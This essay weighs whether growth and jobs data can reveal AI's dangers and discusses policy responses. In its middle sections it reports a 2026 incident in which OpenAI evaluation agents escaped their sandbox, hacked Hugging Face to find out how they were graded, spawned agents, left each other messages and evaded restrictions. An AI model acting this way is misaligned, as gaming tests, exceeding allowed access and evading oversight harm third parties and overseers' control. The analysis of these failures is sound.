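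Growth figures would be more persuasive if they were far enough from normal. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, the economy grows by about 6% a year in 2030, while in their slower one growth has barely accelerated by then. Several years of growth near 6%, with productivity rising as fast in ordinary firms as in the companies that sell AI, would be very hard to reconcile with the slower simulation. Several more years near 2% would be evidence against the faster one, but not against an explosion that begins only once AI has taken over the last few tasks.

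## Whether economic figures show how dangerous AI is

Hanania's argument that AI looks more like a normal technology is about growth and jobs. None of its steps concerns danger, and it doesn't settle whether governments should regulate AI. Disagreeing with Piper doesn't commit him to a position on either question, because Piper assumes in "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?" that AI goes well.

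A technology that looks normal in economic figures can still be dangerous. Nerve gas, for example, is deadly but has never shown up in productivity statistics.

An economic boom would not show whether AI is dangerous either. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias replies that most of the investment advice they have given him was optimistic, such as buying shares in Nvidia. They believe that AI will become transformative and that this has some real chance of leading to human extinction. The first belief matters most to an investor, so the most worried people and the most enthusiastic ones make the same investments. Growth of 10% a year would prove both groups right about AI's power, but they could still disagree about whether it was safe.

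### Why slow diffusion could mean slow harm

Many dangerous uses of AI have to go through the same stages as useful ones. An AI can't black out a city by mismanaging the power grid unless a grid operator has put it in charge, and grid operators are at least as cautious as hospitals. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to do less important work reliably before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at a task like ordering office supplies well before anybody let it run a factory.

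There are physical obstacles too. An AI might write good instructions for making a dangerous virus, but somebody has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, which takes a lot of unwritten knowledge. The need for that kind of knowledge also slows AI down in offices. Armed forces have to buy AI weapons, test them and train with them before using them in a war.

The economic figures are evidence about the dangers that come from depending on AI. If AI were already making most of the decisions in business and government, it would be doing a large share of the economy's work. By the weak-link arithmetic, productivity would then have grown much faster than it has, so people have probably not handed much of the economy over to AI yet.

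But the figures are less reassuring about decisions than about labour. A loan officer who approves whatever the AI recommends has given up control of the decision, but the bank still employs as many loan officers and makes as many loans as before.

### Harm without wide adoption

Growth depends on what typical firms do with AI, whereas an accident or an attack can depend on the single most careless or malicious user. Suppose 20 companies develop powerful AI, and each has an independent 5% chance each year of letting it do serious damage. Any one company will probably avoid serious damage that year, but the chance that at least one company causes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

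Attackers also don't need their victims to adopt AI. A bank may spend years deciding whether to use AI in its systems, but a thief can use AI against the bank in the meantime. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that advanced AI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network without human help. The network had no active defenders, so a company with a good security team should be harder to attack. Even so, criminals could use this ability as soon as they had access to it.

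A thousand criminals who each spent $10,000 a year on AI would account for about one three-millionth of US GDP, too little to notice in the national accounts. Much of the damage they caused might not show up either. If they destroyed $10 billion worth of equipment, GDP would fall only by whatever production the victims lost, because it doesn't subtract losses of existing property. Spending on repairs would count as new output.

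How much warning the economic figures could give therefore depends on how many people have to adopt AI before the harm can happen.

| Danger | Who has to adopt AI first | Early sign in economic figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions hand their decisions over to AI | Most large firms and government agencies | Probably, at least in part |
| Armies use AI weapons recklessly | A few armed forces | Hardly any |
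| Criminals or spies use AI for cyberattacks | A small group | No |
| Somebody makes a biological weapon with AI's help | A small group with laboratory skills and materials | No |
| AI agents do damage while a company is testing them | Only the company that develops them | No |

A person can therefore expect slow economic change and still reject the normal-technology view, as Thompson does in part. *ai is not normal technology* likewise argues that a transformation can be slow and still be different in kind from earlier ones, though it accepts some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions.

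### The Hugging Face incident

The last danger in the table is no longer hypothetical. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during a test of what they could do. The agents then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

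According to Smith (2026), in *Roundup #87*, OpenAI had told these long-lived agents to pursue a single goal and never give up. They went to great lengths to cheat, including starting new agents, cooperating and leaving messages for one another. Other cases from OpenAI's evaluations came out later. In one, agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions on doing so. In another, they attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

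The attack on Hugging Face was not especially sophisticated. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. OpenAI says it had already seen models escaping their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, in late May, but it let the evaluation run anyway (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

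Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, rejected the normal-technology view in a post after the incident. The incident poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that harms come from deploying AI, not from developing it. The agents harmed another company during a test, so the harm didn't depend on customers adopting them. Growth and employment figures could not have indicated that it might happen.

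It is much weaker evidence that AI is turning into something like a separate species. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account in which the agents formed a series of secret "civilizations". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also considers it misleading. Seth accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and concludes that companies need much better evaluations and sandboxes.

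In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) dislike the word "rogue" for a different reason. They worry that it will draw attention away from what OpenAI's managers decided, and so thwart the investigations opened by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

These critics are probably right about the language, but their point is about whom to blame. An agent that nobody has properly contained can do a lot of damage whether or not it has anything like intentions.

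### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Kapoor and Narayanan published a long reply in September 2026, which they present as a middle ground between security experts and the AI safety community. Security experts mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions, while safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The safety researchers expect such failures to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

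Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security experts on the main cause. They say known methods of control would have prevented the incident. Control means limiting what an agent can do even if its goals are bad, for example by cutting off its internet access. They think an extra dollar does more good when spent on control than on alignment. But they don't consider control a solved problem, and they expect it to need steady investment as agents improve.

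They also admit that they paid too little attention to the risks of developing and evaluating AI, as opposed to deploying it widely. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now call cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously, and they think it plausible that better agents will give attackers an advantage over defenders.

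These concessions separate their economic argument from their safety argument. The prediction that hospitals and law firms will take decades to reorganise is as plausible as it was before the incident. But those delays do not protect against an agent that escapes from a test, so their case for safety now depends on how well companies control their agents.

They still think that trouble will build up gradually and visibly. They point out that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and that the public reaction was fierce even though the harm was fairly small.

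There are two problems with taking comfort from this. People catch the agents that hide badly, so the known cases can't show that no agent has hidden well. And a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI did not in May. But the inquiries give other companies a strong reason to act sooner, and whether they do will be a fair test of Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism.

### Resilience or restriction

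In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor recommended resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risks, meaning that society should get better at withstanding and recovering from harm instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of people's hands. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails to steal passwords. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants it for marketing or fraud, so it makes more sense to improve the filters that protect inboxes.

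They argued that drastic measures, taken for fear that nobody could control a superintelligent AI, would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Strict licensing, for instance, could leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. That would increase inequality of wealth and power, one of the harms expected from a normal technology, and leave fewer people able to use AI for defence.

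A reviewer in the law journal Jotwell reads them as arguing that new AI safety laws would be premature because the laws would aim at the wrong targets. The two compared the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

That summary fits Kapoor and Narayanan's current position less well. They now see an urgent need for policies to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for standards on how these companies run themselves, so that the companies use existing control techniques. They describe such standards as a key way to pace the development of advanced AI.

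The warning about drastic measures is conditional on AI staying normal, in which case resilience is the cheaper policy and probably the better one. But if AI becomes powerful enough to kill most people, there may be nobody left to recover. Hanania's figures can't show which is true, because people who expect AI to become dangerous past some threshold also expect ordinary growth before it.

Economic figures are more useful for estimating what a restriction would cost. Suppose AI will eventually raise US output by 10%. A one-year pause would delay that gain by a year, costing about a tenth of one year's GDP, or $3 trillion, even if AI adds very little to growth today. If a catastrophe would cost ten years' GDP, the pause is worth it only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least one percentage point. Better productivity data could improve the guess of 10%, but it would not help determine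 whether a pause would lower the risk by one percentage point or ten, or raise it by leaving defenders with weaker tools.

Waiting for economic evidence could also take too long. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Amodei's similar proposal to start with laws that make AI companies disclose more, then use what governments learn to write stricter rules. Transformer considers this sensible in principle but naive given his own timeline, in which powerful AI was only one or two years away. Economic evidence would probably arrive later than the companies' disclosures, since it takes several quarters to distinguish a new trend from a temporary improvement.

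This argument depends on the timeline behind it. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one wave of alarm about AI a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He blames misleading metaphors for much of the alarm. Repeated early alarms don't prove that the danger is imaginary, but a government that passed emergency laws every time would end up with some bad ones that were hard to repeal. Amodei himself warns that overly prescriptive rules can turn into "safety theater".

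Governments can act on evidence that arrives sooner than GDP figures, such as capability tests and incident reports. A rule requiring companies to halt an evaluation when their agents escape the sandbox would have applied to OpenAI in late May. The rule would burden companies very little if AI is a normal technology, and governments could adopt it without agreement on when superintelligence will arrive.
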